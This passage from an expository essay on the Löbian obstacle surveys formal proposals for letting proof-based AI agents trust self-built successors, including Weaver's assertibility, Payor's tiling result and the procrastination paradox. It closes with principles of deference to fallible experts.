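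Each generation is also worse at mathematics than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that may grow many new ones after each cut, but the growth rules guarantee that she eventually wins, whatever order she cuts in. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights. Adding the soundness schema gives a stronger system that can, because it proves that Peano Arithmetic has a proof for each height and concludes that the claim is true at every height. An agent that wanted more capable successors would instead lose abilities of this kind with each one it built.

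Relaxing the rule instead, so that the agent may also act on a proof that it could prove an action acceptable, would permit every action. Call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, that is, Acc(*a*) ↔ (Safe(*a*) ∨ □Acc(*a*)). Then □Acc(*a*) → Acc(*a*) follows directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves Acc(*a*) for every action, safe or not. Like Henkin's sentence, "*a* is acceptable" is provable because it follows from its own provability. A chain of such proofs therefore need not end in a proof of safety.

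### Two constructions that keep trust from running out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each agent approves the next and no agent's reasoning is weaker than a fixed minimum.

One approach uses an infinite series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each containing T. The axioms of each theory include the soundness schema for the next one, so no theory has its own soundness schema among its axioms. The simplest version is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that T₁ has a matching proof for anything T₀ proves. The axioms of T₀ also imply that what T₁ proves is true, so T₀ can prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

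The repair adds a condition to the axioms. Tₙ now has the axiom that if *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. ZF is a standard system of set theory, much stronger than arithmetic. Anyone can check the condition for a particular *n* by decoding it, so each theory can still prove that whatever the next one proves is true. But T₀ can match all its proofs with proofs in T₁ only if the condition holds for every *n*, that is, only if ZF is consistent, which T₀ cannot prove.

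The resulting series is consistent if ZF is. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. The proof would have to use a false axiom, which could only be one of the new soundness axioms. That axiom is false only if its condition holds and T₁ proves a falsehood. The proof in T₁ must then use a false axiom too, and so on through the series. The condition would therefore hold for every *n*, so ZF would be consistent. A modest extension of arithmetic can formalise this argument, so if T₀ were inconsistent, that extension could prove the consistency of ZF, which it is too weak to do.

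However, this gives the agents a false belief if mathematicians are right that ZF is consistent. T₀ can still show that assuming ZF is consistent leads to a contradiction, because under that assumption it can prove its own soundness, so it proves that ZF is inconsistent. The agent believes that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, although every number it checks turns out not to. Its theory is true only of the nonstandard numbers that Arbital used to explain why provability does not guarantee truth.

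The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory with an extra constant κ. This constant stands for a natural number, but the theory contains no information about which one. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves S, then S is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. For a sentence that does not mention κ, this is the soundness schema with the added condition that κ is greater than 0, which the theory cannot prove.

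This theory is consistent too. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If they are all true when κ is some number *n*, then everything the theory proves is also true for that value, which makes the axioms true when κ is *n* + 1. So the axioms are true whichever natural number κ is.

Now suppose that each agent acts only if it can prove that things will stay safe for κ more steps. The successor has such a proof for each of its actions. The parent can conclude only that things will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor starts. But the successor starts one step later, so this covers the κ steps that the parent's rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Parent and successor can therefore use the same theory and the same rule forever.

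It is unclear what κ would mean to a real agent. The agent behaves as if it were responsible for the future only up to some unspecified time. Someone outside the system can argue that κ might be any number, so the agent's actions are safe for any number of steps, but the agent itself cannot draw this conclusion.

### Replacing provability with assertibility

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) begins with an easier task than building a successor. An agent is allowed to take some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, the agent's own system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The agent now knows that T proves A, but it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The same problem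 can arise without an assistant if the agent has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long to write out.

One could let the agent act on "T proves A" as well as on A. But even if the agent has proved that, for each number, T proves that the number has some property, it still may not be able to conclude that every number has it. For example, T can prove that, for each number, T proves that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in T. Either the number doesn't, and T can prove this by checking, or it does, and then T proves everything. If T could conclude from this that no number codes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency. The agent might also prove "either A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half.

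Ignoring every mention of provability would go too far. Peano Arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

Weaver's solution is to add a different notion to the system. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write W(A) for "A is assertible". Weaver's axioms include the following:

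- If A, then W(A).
- If W(A → B) and W(A), then W(B).
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- "Every number has property P" is assertible exactly when, for each number, it is assertible that the number has P.

Weaver leaves out the axiom W(A) → A, the step from "assertible" to "true". He considers it circular because it would affirm every justification at once, including any that relied on the axiom itself. He also does not assume that a sentence about assertibility must be either true or false.

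These omissions prevent the sentence L, "L is not assertible", from leading to a contradiction. If L is true, then by the first axiom it is assertible, which contradicts what L states. So the agent can prove that L is false. If the agent could also infer that whatever is assertible is true, it could conclude that L, being false, is not assertible. That is what L states, so L would be true as well. Without that inference, the argument stops before reaching a contradiction.

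The system can then prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. An extra axiom states that its main axioms are assertible, and its rule of inference derives only assertible sentences from assertible sentences. So the system can show, line by line, that every sentence in any proof is assertible. This is the mathematician's argument for the soundness of Peano Arithmetic, with assertibility in place of truth, and the whole argument works inside the system.

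The agent still can't conclude that its theorems are true, so Weaver changes the rule for action so that W(A) permits any action that A permits. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent can conclude W(A) and act. The same rule covers the other cases, because W(A) follows from "A is true or provable" whichever alternative holds, and a general claim about numbers is assertible when each number has its own proof.

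A rule that permits more actions could permit bad ones. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. For example, Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. So the agent's rule is safe only if its axioms are true, and the agent is no closer to proving that they are.

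Weaver says that delegating actions is much harder, since the parent has to approve every judgement the successor might make. The parent could avoid this by letting the successor search for proofs but not act. Otherwise, his solution needs an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next by 1. The parent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that W is applied κ₁ times. The successor has the same rule with κ₂, so if it acts, it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂. The parent can show that this theorem is assertible, which adds one more W, and κ₂ + 1 is κ₁. So building the successor satisfies the parent's rule.

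Ordinary natural numbers cannot keep decreasing by 1 for ever, but the axioms for the constants are still consistent, because any finite number of them can be true together. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. His agents therefore depend on much the same device as parametric polymorphism. He thought such a device was probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

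### Giving up "knowing that one knows"

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to keep the step from knowledge to truth and instead gives up the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Most logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe what an agent knows or believes include this principle, which corresponds to condition (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem. The other conditions hold if the agent can think about self-referential sentences, which Ahrenbach argues people can do.

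Standard logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence. Standard logics of belief assume only that an agent does not believe a contradiction. But the agent believes this about itself too, so it ends up believing a contradiction, just as a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Ahrenbach says that these logics "crash". His two "Löb-safe" logics still assume that knowledge is true and belief is consistent, but they allow an agent to know something without knowing that it knows it.

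Löb's proof fails without the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, but dropping this principle is not always enough. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence." If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, and the sentence is true. This reasoning proves the sentence, so if the agent knows every theorem of the logic, it knows this one too, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use the dropped principle. So a logic in which everything the agent knows is true must also restrict which theorems the agent knows or which sentences it can form.

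Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent can't make the trade, because its conclusions are what T proves and condition (c) holds for provability in any system of this strength.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In 2025 James Payor proposed a simpler way for a program to accept its own copy, in *Working through a small tiling result*. A bot is either offered chocolate or shown another bot and asked whether it accepts that bot as its successor. Its designer wants it to take the chocolate, and wants every chain of successors to keep taking it.

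Call a bot good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (To avoid circularity, the formal definition is that every bot in every finite chain of accepted successors takes the chocolate.) Suppose that bot B takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. B accepts a copy of itself only if T proves that B is good, which means proving

for every Y, □Good(Y) → Good(Y).

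Let Y be a bot that refuses chocolate. T can prove that Y is not good, so for this Y the line amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the consistency of T. If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so B rejects its own copy.

Payor's change is to the definition. A bot is now good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good*. The definition mentions itself only inside a claim about provability, so the diagonal lemma can supply it. Let B* be a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. To show that B* is good*, T has to prove

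for every Y, □Good*(Y) → □Good*(Y).

This is trivially true, so B* accepts its own copy. It also accepts the original B, and every successor that B would have accepted.

The definition of an "acceptable" action, which allowed any action, also replaced safety with a claim about later proofs. But an action could be acceptable merely because T proved it acceptable, whereas a bot is good* only if it takes the chocolate itself rather than leaving that to its successors.

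B* proves that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof that the successor is good*, but it never proves that its successors will take the chocolate. Someone who believes that T is sound can conclude from each proof in turn that the next bot takes the chocolate. The designer has to supply this belief, because B* does not have it.

A reader objected that many properties might satisfy a self-referential definition like this one. In that case, a bot would trust its exact copies but not bots whose designers had picked another property. He withdrew the objection because T proves, by Löb's theorem, that all these properties are equivalent, which helps the bots trust each other.

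Payor calls his solution brittle and gives an example of a bot that B* wrongly rejects. This bot accepts a successor when T proves that T proves that the successor is good*. If T is sound, this rule is as safe as B*'s own. But to accept such a bot, B* would need T to prove □□Good*(Y) → □Good*(Y) for every Y. For a Y that refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T could prove that only if it also proved its own inconsistency. So B* still can't trust T's proofs in general. The method works for successors that search for proofs in a particular way, because the definition of good* can be fitted to that search. Payor also says that a commenter had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

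Payor suspects the underlying problem is proof length. For any fixed length, T can prove that if S has a proof no longer than that, then S is true, because T can check every candidate. Löb's theorem applies when a single proof of fixed length has to cover later proofs of every length. B* avoids this by postponing each proof until the successor appears. Payor has no precise theory of why this works, and the relevant mathematics is incomplete. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of S might have to be, given a proof of "if T proves S, then S" that is *k* symbols long. An answer would help show how the obstacle affects agents that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

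### Does the obstacle matter?

In a 2013 online discussion, a critic argued that the obstacle was unlikely to matter in practice. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, but engineers routinely prove such properties of particular programs. Their tools report that a program meets its specification, that it doesn't, or that the result is inconclusive. If the result for a proposed modification was inconclusive, an AI could try a different one, and it could favour modifications that are easy to verify.

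A defender of the research replied that this was a different problem. Those working on the obstacle wanted an agent to approve the successors it would have most reason to build, which reason as generally as it does, rather than to decide the safety of every possible program. Another participant explained that the tools search for forms of proof designed by human programmers, without having to assert that their own reasoning is sound. A tool can show, for example, that a loop will end because some variable decreases each time round. This method is little help with the millionth successor in a chain, whose design nobody can yet understand. Trusting that successor requires a general argument that each agent builds only what it has proved safe.

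The critic also suggested requiring a safety proof for every modification. The defender pointed out that the research starts from this rule. It sounds safe to us because we believe that anything proved safe is safe, but the AI cannot use that reasoning to approve a successor with the same rule.

The defender seems right that verifying ordinary programs does not solve this problem, but his case that an AI would need proofs is weaker. He imagined an AI making billions of changes to itself. If each of a billion changes had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its values, the values would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Raising that to 99 per cent would require cutting the risk from each change to about one in 100 billion. The defender doubted that ordinary human reasoning could be that reliable, and he knew of no method except formal proof that could. The critic thought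 that some less formal kind of reasoning would probably be safe enough. Neither could point to a working example. The defender acknowledged that he could not describe a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, because he could not yet describe any general AI in enough detail.

Proofs might not provide this much confidence anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on assumed probabilities, including for the reliability of its memory. A proof can be much more secure when it concerns only code. For example, the parent might prove that the new method of sorting addresses always gives the same output as the old one. If a rule allowed any change that provably left the parent's choices the same, the parent could adopt the faster method without proving its own soundness. But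 this rule would not let it build a successor that makes better choices.

An online essay challenged the obstacle differently, arguing that any agent that acts on its proofs already treats its logic as sound. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason perfectly from the rules it has and still be wrong about a real game. The truth of its conclusions depends on how its symbols correspond to the world, which the logic alone cannot settle. The author therefore placed the belief in soundness outside the logic, at the point where the agent applies a finished proof to the world. The belief would cover proofs from any source, so the agent could rely on another agent's proofs as much as on its own.

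A critic asked what an agent with this belief would do differently. If the belief affects its decisions, the agent is in effect using a stronger system, T plus the claim that T is sound. It can then trust agents that use T alone, but not its own copy, which also uses the stronger system. If the belief does not affect its decisions, it cannot help the agent approve a successor. The author replied that both agents could hold the belief as long as they accepted only proofs in T. He thought that whether the successor would then act as promised was a separate problem. The critic considered it the original problem, since the parent wants to delegate actions as well as the search for proofs. The critic later conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

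The belief the essay describes is enough to justify using another agent's proof once that proof exists. But in the 2013 model, the parent has to approve its successor before the successor's proofs exist, and the parent's rule still requires a proof in T that the parent doesn't have. Solving this requires changing the rule, as Weaver and Payor do.

### What the refusal says about the copy

If T is sound, every action the copy takes will achieve the goal, because the copy acts only on proofs in T. The parent's refusal is no evidence against this, since Löb's theorem applies to sound systems too. The obstacle only prevents the parent from proving in T that all the copy's future proofs in T will have true conclusions.

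An agent that doesn't insist on proof may be able to use other kinds of certificate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that estimates a quantity using arguments that later arguments can overturn. Suppose it finds an argument that there is another argument for the quantity being large. If the estimator trusts itself, it should raise its estimate immediately, without finding that second argument. The paper describes this kind of self-trust as plausible, since Löb's theorem and similar results do not seem to apply to the estimator, but does not prove that it is possible.

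Set theory provides an example. ZFC, which is ZF with one more axiom, proves that for every finite set of its axioms there is a proof in ZFC that the set is consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so this looks like strong support for the consistency of ZFC. But by Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. An estimator could still count the result as evidence of consistency, and revise its estimate if someone found a contradiction. An agent that reasoned this way might approve a near-copy of itself on similar grounds, although it would have to accept some chance of being wrong each time.

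## A chain of agents that each leave the task to the next

A proof-based agent will not build a copy of itself, even when the copy is sound. This looks like a defect, and a designer could remove it by adding an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes what could then go wrong, using an agent with a very easy task.

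The agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice again, so its successor is simply itself one step later. Its rule is to press unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I don't press now. At the next step my successor will follow the same rule as I do.
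2. So my successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will press it.
3. If my successor presses it, I have what I want.
4. If my successor proves that a later agent will press it, then a later agent will, because whatever my successor proves is true.
5. Someone will press the button in either case, so I don't need to press it now.

The agent waits. Its successor is in the same situation, makes the same argument and also waits, as does every agent after it. Nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do the work later.

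### Nothing fixes the value of waiting

The agents in this model have a default action and a component that looks for better ones. An agent departs from the default only if this component supplies a valid proof that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. Here the default is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth *v*, the value of the successor's choice. If the successor presses, *v* = 1. If the successor waits, its choice is also worth *v*, so the agent learns only that *v* = *v*, which doesn't determine *v*.

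Every number satisfies that equation, so the value has to come from the agent's trust. The successor would wait only if it had a proof that *v* is at least 1, and the agent accepts the conclusion of that proof. But the successor's proof depends on trusting the next agent's proof, and so on without end. A commenter on the online post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* described this as an induction with no base case. Each agent has shown only that its own belief is true if the next agent's belief is true. If agent 100 presses the button, the 99 agents before it were right to expect a later press, but their argument for waiting would have been the same if nobody ever pressed it and they were all wrong.

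An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot take step 4, because ZFC cannot prove its own soundness. Without a proof that waiting is good enough, the agent presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox.

The paradox affects consistent agents as well as those that prove their own soundness, which are inconsistent by Löb's theorem. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite series of theories, each theory proves the soundness of the next, and agents that use the series still put off the button forever. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that explains why. In any infinite series of this kind whose theories include Peano Arithmetic, every theory is false of the ordinary natural numbers and can be true only of nonstandard ones. The agents believe that someone presses the button at some numbered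 step, but nobody presses it at any ordinary step, so only a nonstandard number could make this belief true. The proof assumes that a formula of arithmetic can describe the series, as it must if an artificial agent is to use it.

### A chain with a deadline

Now suppose the button stops working after step 10, and all the agents know this. Agent 10 cannot leave the task to anyone, so waiting is worth 0 and it presses. Agent 9 can prove that agent 10 will press, so it can safely wait. Agent 8 can rely on agent 9 to either press or leave the task to agent 10, and the same reasoning extends back to agent 1. Even if the first nine agents all wait, agent 10 will press the button. The same argument failed before, but it works here because agent 10's decision does not depend on a later agent.

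Mathematicians call a relation like this well-founded, which here means that every chain of agents relying on later agents ends, even if the future is endless. For example, the first agent could start a countdown at 1,000 and require each successor to hand on a smaller number.

Some readers of the post doubted that the paradox mattered, because it did not seem possible in real life for agents to pass a task on forever, and because many methods of reasoning fail when an agent can wait as long as it likes. One of them also gave the best reply he knew to this objection, which was that even in an infinite situation, a human can see immediately that the button needs pressing now. A formal theory that does not reach this conclusion has therefore failed to capture how humans reason.

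The paradox can also arise in a finite world if the agents don't know when the chain ends. If the button stops working after step 10 but agent 10 expects an eleventh step, it will wait like the others. The agents have to expect the chain to end, but they don't need to know exactly when. If each agent believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the button will fail before the next step, waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing is worth 1, so the first agent presses immediately.

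### Repairs that allow less trust

To work backwards from a deadline, the first agent has to work out what every later agent would do before it can choose, which violates the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares consider avoiding this with the descending chain, in which each agent approves a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If the first agent starts seven levels above ZFC, the agents could put off pressing the button seven times, but the one that uses ZFC itself would have to press it. However, this also limits the first agent to seven rewrites of itself, which Fallenstein and Soares do not find satisfactory.

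*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives a more promising repair, which allows an endless series of successors but limits what each agent trusts them about. Fallenstein keeps the kind of checkable condition that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used in their infinite series but weakens the axiom so that it states only that the next theory is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all the new theories are consistent too. Their added axioms are then true, so the theories are also sound.

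Consistency is enough to justify trusting some of the statements a theory proves. Suppose a computer could simulate the world, and the next theory proves that the agent will never destroy the world. If this were false, the agent would destroy the world at some definite step, and the theory could prove that too, because a simulation up to that step can be written out as a proof. The theory would then contradict itself. So if the theory is consistent, the agent will never destroy the world.

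This argument does not work for a promise that someone will eventually press the button. If nobody ever does, the promise still doesn't definitely fail at any step, since someone might press it later. A consistent theory can therefore prove the promise even though it is false. An agent that uses Fallenstein's series can trust its successors to avoid a disaster, but it has no general reason to trust them to finish a task with no deadline.

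Fallenstein and Soares extend the repair to expected utility by using discounting, which gives less weight to later utility. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for all future steps have a finite sum. If an agent wrongly claims that one action has at least as much total utility as another, a long enough finite calculation will show the mistake, because the remaining steps have too little weight to change the result. Such comparisons are therefore the kind of claim that Fallenstein's agents can trust.

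For example, suppose each step has 0.9 times the weight of the step before, starting from 1, so the weights add up to 10. Pressing the button now would yield 0.5 units of utility at every step, for a total of 5. A successor with a better tool could press it one step later and get 0.6 units per step from then on, for a total of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so waiting one step is better. But no successor can get more than 1 unit per step, so pressing the button after a delay of *n* steps is worth at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This maximum is 5.3 for a delay of six steps and 4.8 for a delay of seven. If the first agent has a sound proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing now, some agent must press the button within six steps.

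Discounting makes the agent care when the button is pressed, although it originally did not. For some goals this seems wrong. In the discussion of the post, one participant asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. An agent that discounts has to answer yes. With the weights above, the first 44 steps contain 99 per cent of all possible value.

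An agent that uses Fallenstein's series also has to change theories even if it wants to stay exactly as it is, because it trusts the next theory but not its own. According to a list of open problems on LessWrong, such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. Most proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement are worse off, according to the same list, because they cannot prove that they will stay safe and so want to destroy themselves. Parametric polymorphism avoids both this problem and the procrastination paradox, but an agent that uses it trusts an exact copy of itself for only some of its goals.

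The repairs also don't carry over to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite is useful. Its default is to remain a Gödel machine, so it has to prove that a rewrite is better than leaving the decision to its later self. Because it cannot prove that its own system is consistent, it cannot rule out that its later self will find a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some action is best, and happen to choose the ideal action. So it cannot prove that any rewrite would do better. Fallenstein and Soares left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

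### The same paradox with probabilities

The Löbian obstacle need not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities, but the procrastination paradox still can. Fallenstein and Soares, citing a 2014 note by Fallenstein, report that a probabilistic system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues to get around the obstacle has the paradox "in almost the same form". The post on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works through a simpler version. Its agents use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give some output, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

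Let *a*ₙ be the probability that agent *n* presses the button, and *b*ₙ the probability that agent *n* or some later agent presses it. Agent *n* must press if *b*ₙ₊₁ is less than 1, and otherwise can press or not. Suppose *b*ₙ is less than 1 for some agent *n*. Then *b*ₙ₊₁ is also less than 1, because it cannot be greater than *b*ₙ. So agent *n* must press, which makes *b*ₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. Every *b*ₙ must therefore be 1. No agent then has to press, and every *a*ₙ can be 0. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button and probability 0 to each particular agent pressing it.

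Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If each agent has probability 0 of pressing, the probability that any of the first n agents presses is 0 for every n. The probability that anyone ever presses is the limit of these probabilities as n grows, so it is also 0. The oracle's answers only have to agree from each agent to the next, so they need not match this limit.

The problem would remain even if the agents were less than certain that a later agent will press the button. Suppose every agent gains 1 unit of utility if the button is pressed, the agent that presses it loses 0.02, and each agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to a later agent pressing it. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.99 and pressing has 0.98, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button, even though each agent's estimate matches the next agent's.

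The proof for Christiano's system is similar, but it does not define a later press by this kind of recursion. Fallenstein again suggested making very late actions matter very little, and one participant thought it was probably possible to prove that this would work. A commenter on *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considered weakening the system's trust in its own probabilities until it could no longer prove that a press was likely. The replies left it unclear whether a useful version exists.

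### Copies and notebooks

Unsupported trust can also arise without any delay. The list of open problems on LessWrong describes an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself act in the same situation. The agent knows that its copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could apparently save time by taking the same action without proving it safe again. A commenter objected that an infallible predictor could then tell the agent which action it was about to take. The agent would conclude that it must have good grounds for this action, and would take it, whatever it was. The commenter wanted a guarantee that, for every decision, some version of the agent had checked the action. The list's author then added the condition that the copy must have decided for itself, or at least that any chain of copying must have a beginning.

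This condition would allow some trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the entry a week later. As with a report from Weaver's assistant, it can conclude that a proof exists but not that the theorem is true. A standard proof-based agent therefore rejects both the notebook and the argument for leaving the button to its successor, while an agent that fully trusts its own proofs accepts both. Neither design distinguishes between the two cases. The notebook deserves more trust because, although its entry may depend on earlier ones, the agent proved the first entry without relying on another note.

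## A student and a fallible teacher

A proof-based agent either accepts everything in its notebook or rejects everything. A student usually relies on her teacher without needing an argument that everything the teacher concludes is true. Suppose the student gets 60 per cent of questions with two possible answers right when she works alone, and the teacher gets 80 per cent right. If the student has to give an answer, she does better by giving the teacher's, although she expects one in five of those answers to be wrong.

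She should defer to the teacher even when her own reasoning gives a different answer. If they make mistakes independently, they disagree on 44 questions in every 100, and the teacher is right on 32 of those 44, or about 73 per cent. They agree on the other 56 and are right on 48 of them, or about 86 per cent.

Now suppose the student may leave a question blank. A right answer gains G marks and a wrong one loses L. Giving the teacher's answer gains her 0.8G − 0.2L marks on average, which is positive only if L is less than 4G. Giving her own answer has a positive average gain only if L is less than 1.5G. So if a right answer gains 1 mark and a wrong one loses 3, she should give the teacher's answer if she has it, but leave the question blank if she has only her own. If a wrong answer loses 5, she should answer only when she and the teacher agree. Their shared answer is right 86 per cent of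 the time, which justifies answering if L is less than about 6G.

A source that is right with probability *r* justifies acting while L/G is less than *r*/(1 − *r*). At 99 per cent reliability, the loss must be less than 99 times the gain. The limit disappears only at certainty, so a student who fully believed everything the teacher said would answer however large the penalty.

The student can also trust the teacher on only some subjects. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are about chemistry, where the teacher is right 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are about history, where he does no better than chance. His overall score is still 80 per cent. A student who is right 60 per cent of the time on both subjects should copy his chemistry answers and ignore his history answers, which raises her score to about 83 per cent. She can risk up to 19 times what she stands to gain on his chemistry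 answers, but should take no extra risk on his history answers.

### Deference and reflection

A teacher can give a probability instead of a plain answer, so a rule for deference has to cover degrees of belief. Let P be the student's probabilities, and let J(A) be the probability that the expert gives to a claim A, whatever it turns out to be. The simplest rule, strict deference, is

P(A | J(A) = *x*) = *x*.

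If the student supposes that the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to A, then on that supposition she assigns it 0.7 too. Pettigrew and Titelbaum's *Deference Done Right* (2014) lists several candidates for the role of expert, including highly rational people, objective chances, and one's own future and current degrees of belief.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which requires strict deference to one's later self. Suppose the student will read a chapter by Friday and thinks she is equally likely to then give some claim probability 0.9 or 0.3. By the principle, her probability today should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If she were certain that she would give the claim 0.9 on Friday, she should give it 0.9 today. Van Fraassen (1995) generalised the principle and replied to critics, most of whom had raised cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw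 that the sirens' song would impair his judgement.

One reason to reject the principle is that the expert may be impaired. Another is that even an unimpaired expert who is a good judge may not be sure that she is one.

### Judges who doubt themselves

A modest judge is not certain that her own opinions are the right ones. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that anyone who takes disagreement seriously has to be modest. If you and a colleague look at the same two spoons, you might be confident that the top one is longer while she is not. If you were certain that your shared evidence supported your confidence, you would conclude that she had misread it, and you would learn nothing about the spoons from her doubts. Her doubts can lower your confidence only if you already thought you might have misread the evidence yourself.

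Strict deference fails with such judges. One example in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) has two possible judges, teachers we can call Ada and Ben. On a true-or-false question, Ada gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.2. Everyone knows that only one of them prepared properly, and that the prepared teacher, who is the judge, leans towards the right answer, but nobody knows which of them it is. The answer is therefore "true" exactly when Ada is the judge, so Ada is 90 per cent confident that she is the judge, and Ben is 80 per cent confident that he is.

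The student starts by giving "true" a probability of 0.5. If she learns that the judge gives it 0.9, strict deference requires her to give it 0.9 too. But she now knows that the judge is Ada, so the answer must be "true", and her probability should be 1. The same problem arises with any modest judge, because a modest judge gives a probability below 1 to being the judge, while anyone who supposes that that person is the judge has to give it probability 1.

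Adam Elga's diagnosis, as Dorst reports it, is that the student has learned something the judge did not know. She should therefore adopt the opinion that the judge would have after learning it too. Writing *j* for a complete set of probabilities that the judge might have, his revised principle is

P(A | J = *j*) = *j*(A | J = *j*).

This gives the right result here, because Ada would also become certain of "true" if she learned that she was the judge. When the judge is certain of being the judge, the extra information changes nothing, so Elga's principle is the same as strict deference.

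But Elga's principle also allows deference to a judge who is always wrong. Suppose Ada instead gives "true" a probability of 0.2 and Ben gives it 0.8, while the answer is still "true" exactly when Ada is the judge. Ada would still become certain of "true" on learning that she was the judge, and Ben would become certain of "false", so the student still satisfies the principle. Yet if a right bet wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 1, the judge loses every time, while the student would break even by choosing for herself. The principle constrains what she thinks of the opinions the judge would have with more information, but it doesn't usefully constrain what she thinks of the judge's current opinions.

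### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues replace "exactly" with "at least". Let X be any quantity, such as next week's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and let J(X) be the judge's estimate of it, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by the judge's probabilities. The student has Total Trust in the judge if, for every quantity X and every number *t*,

E(X | J(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E is the student's own estimate. In words, given that the judge's estimate is at least *t*, hers is at least *t*. A claim counts as a quantity with value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the rule covers probabilities as well.

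Dorst explains that this version survives modesty because an exact report can be evidence in an unexpected direction. If the student hears that the judge gives "true" exactly 0.2, she learns that this is the lowest probability the judge could have given, and her own drops to 0. If she hears that it is at least 0.2, she learns nothing and stays at 0.5, and if she hears that it is at least 0.9, she goes to 1. Both responses satisfy the rule. The judge who is always wrong fails the test, because a report of at least 0.8 would make the student certain of "false".

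The central theorem is that the student has Total Trust in the judge exactly when, in every decision with finitely many options, she expects to do at least as well by letting the judge's probabilities choose for her as by choosing any option herself.

An example shows why delegation requires Total Trust. Suppose the student's estimate of X, given that the judge's estimate is at least 10, is only 8, and the judge's estimate is never between 9 and 10. Offer the student a choice between a prize worth X and a fixed prize worth 9.5. The judge would choose X exactly when the judge's estimate was at least 10. In those cases the student expects X to be worth only 8, and in all others the judge takes the fixed prize. So the student should take the fixed prize rather than delegate the choice to the judge.

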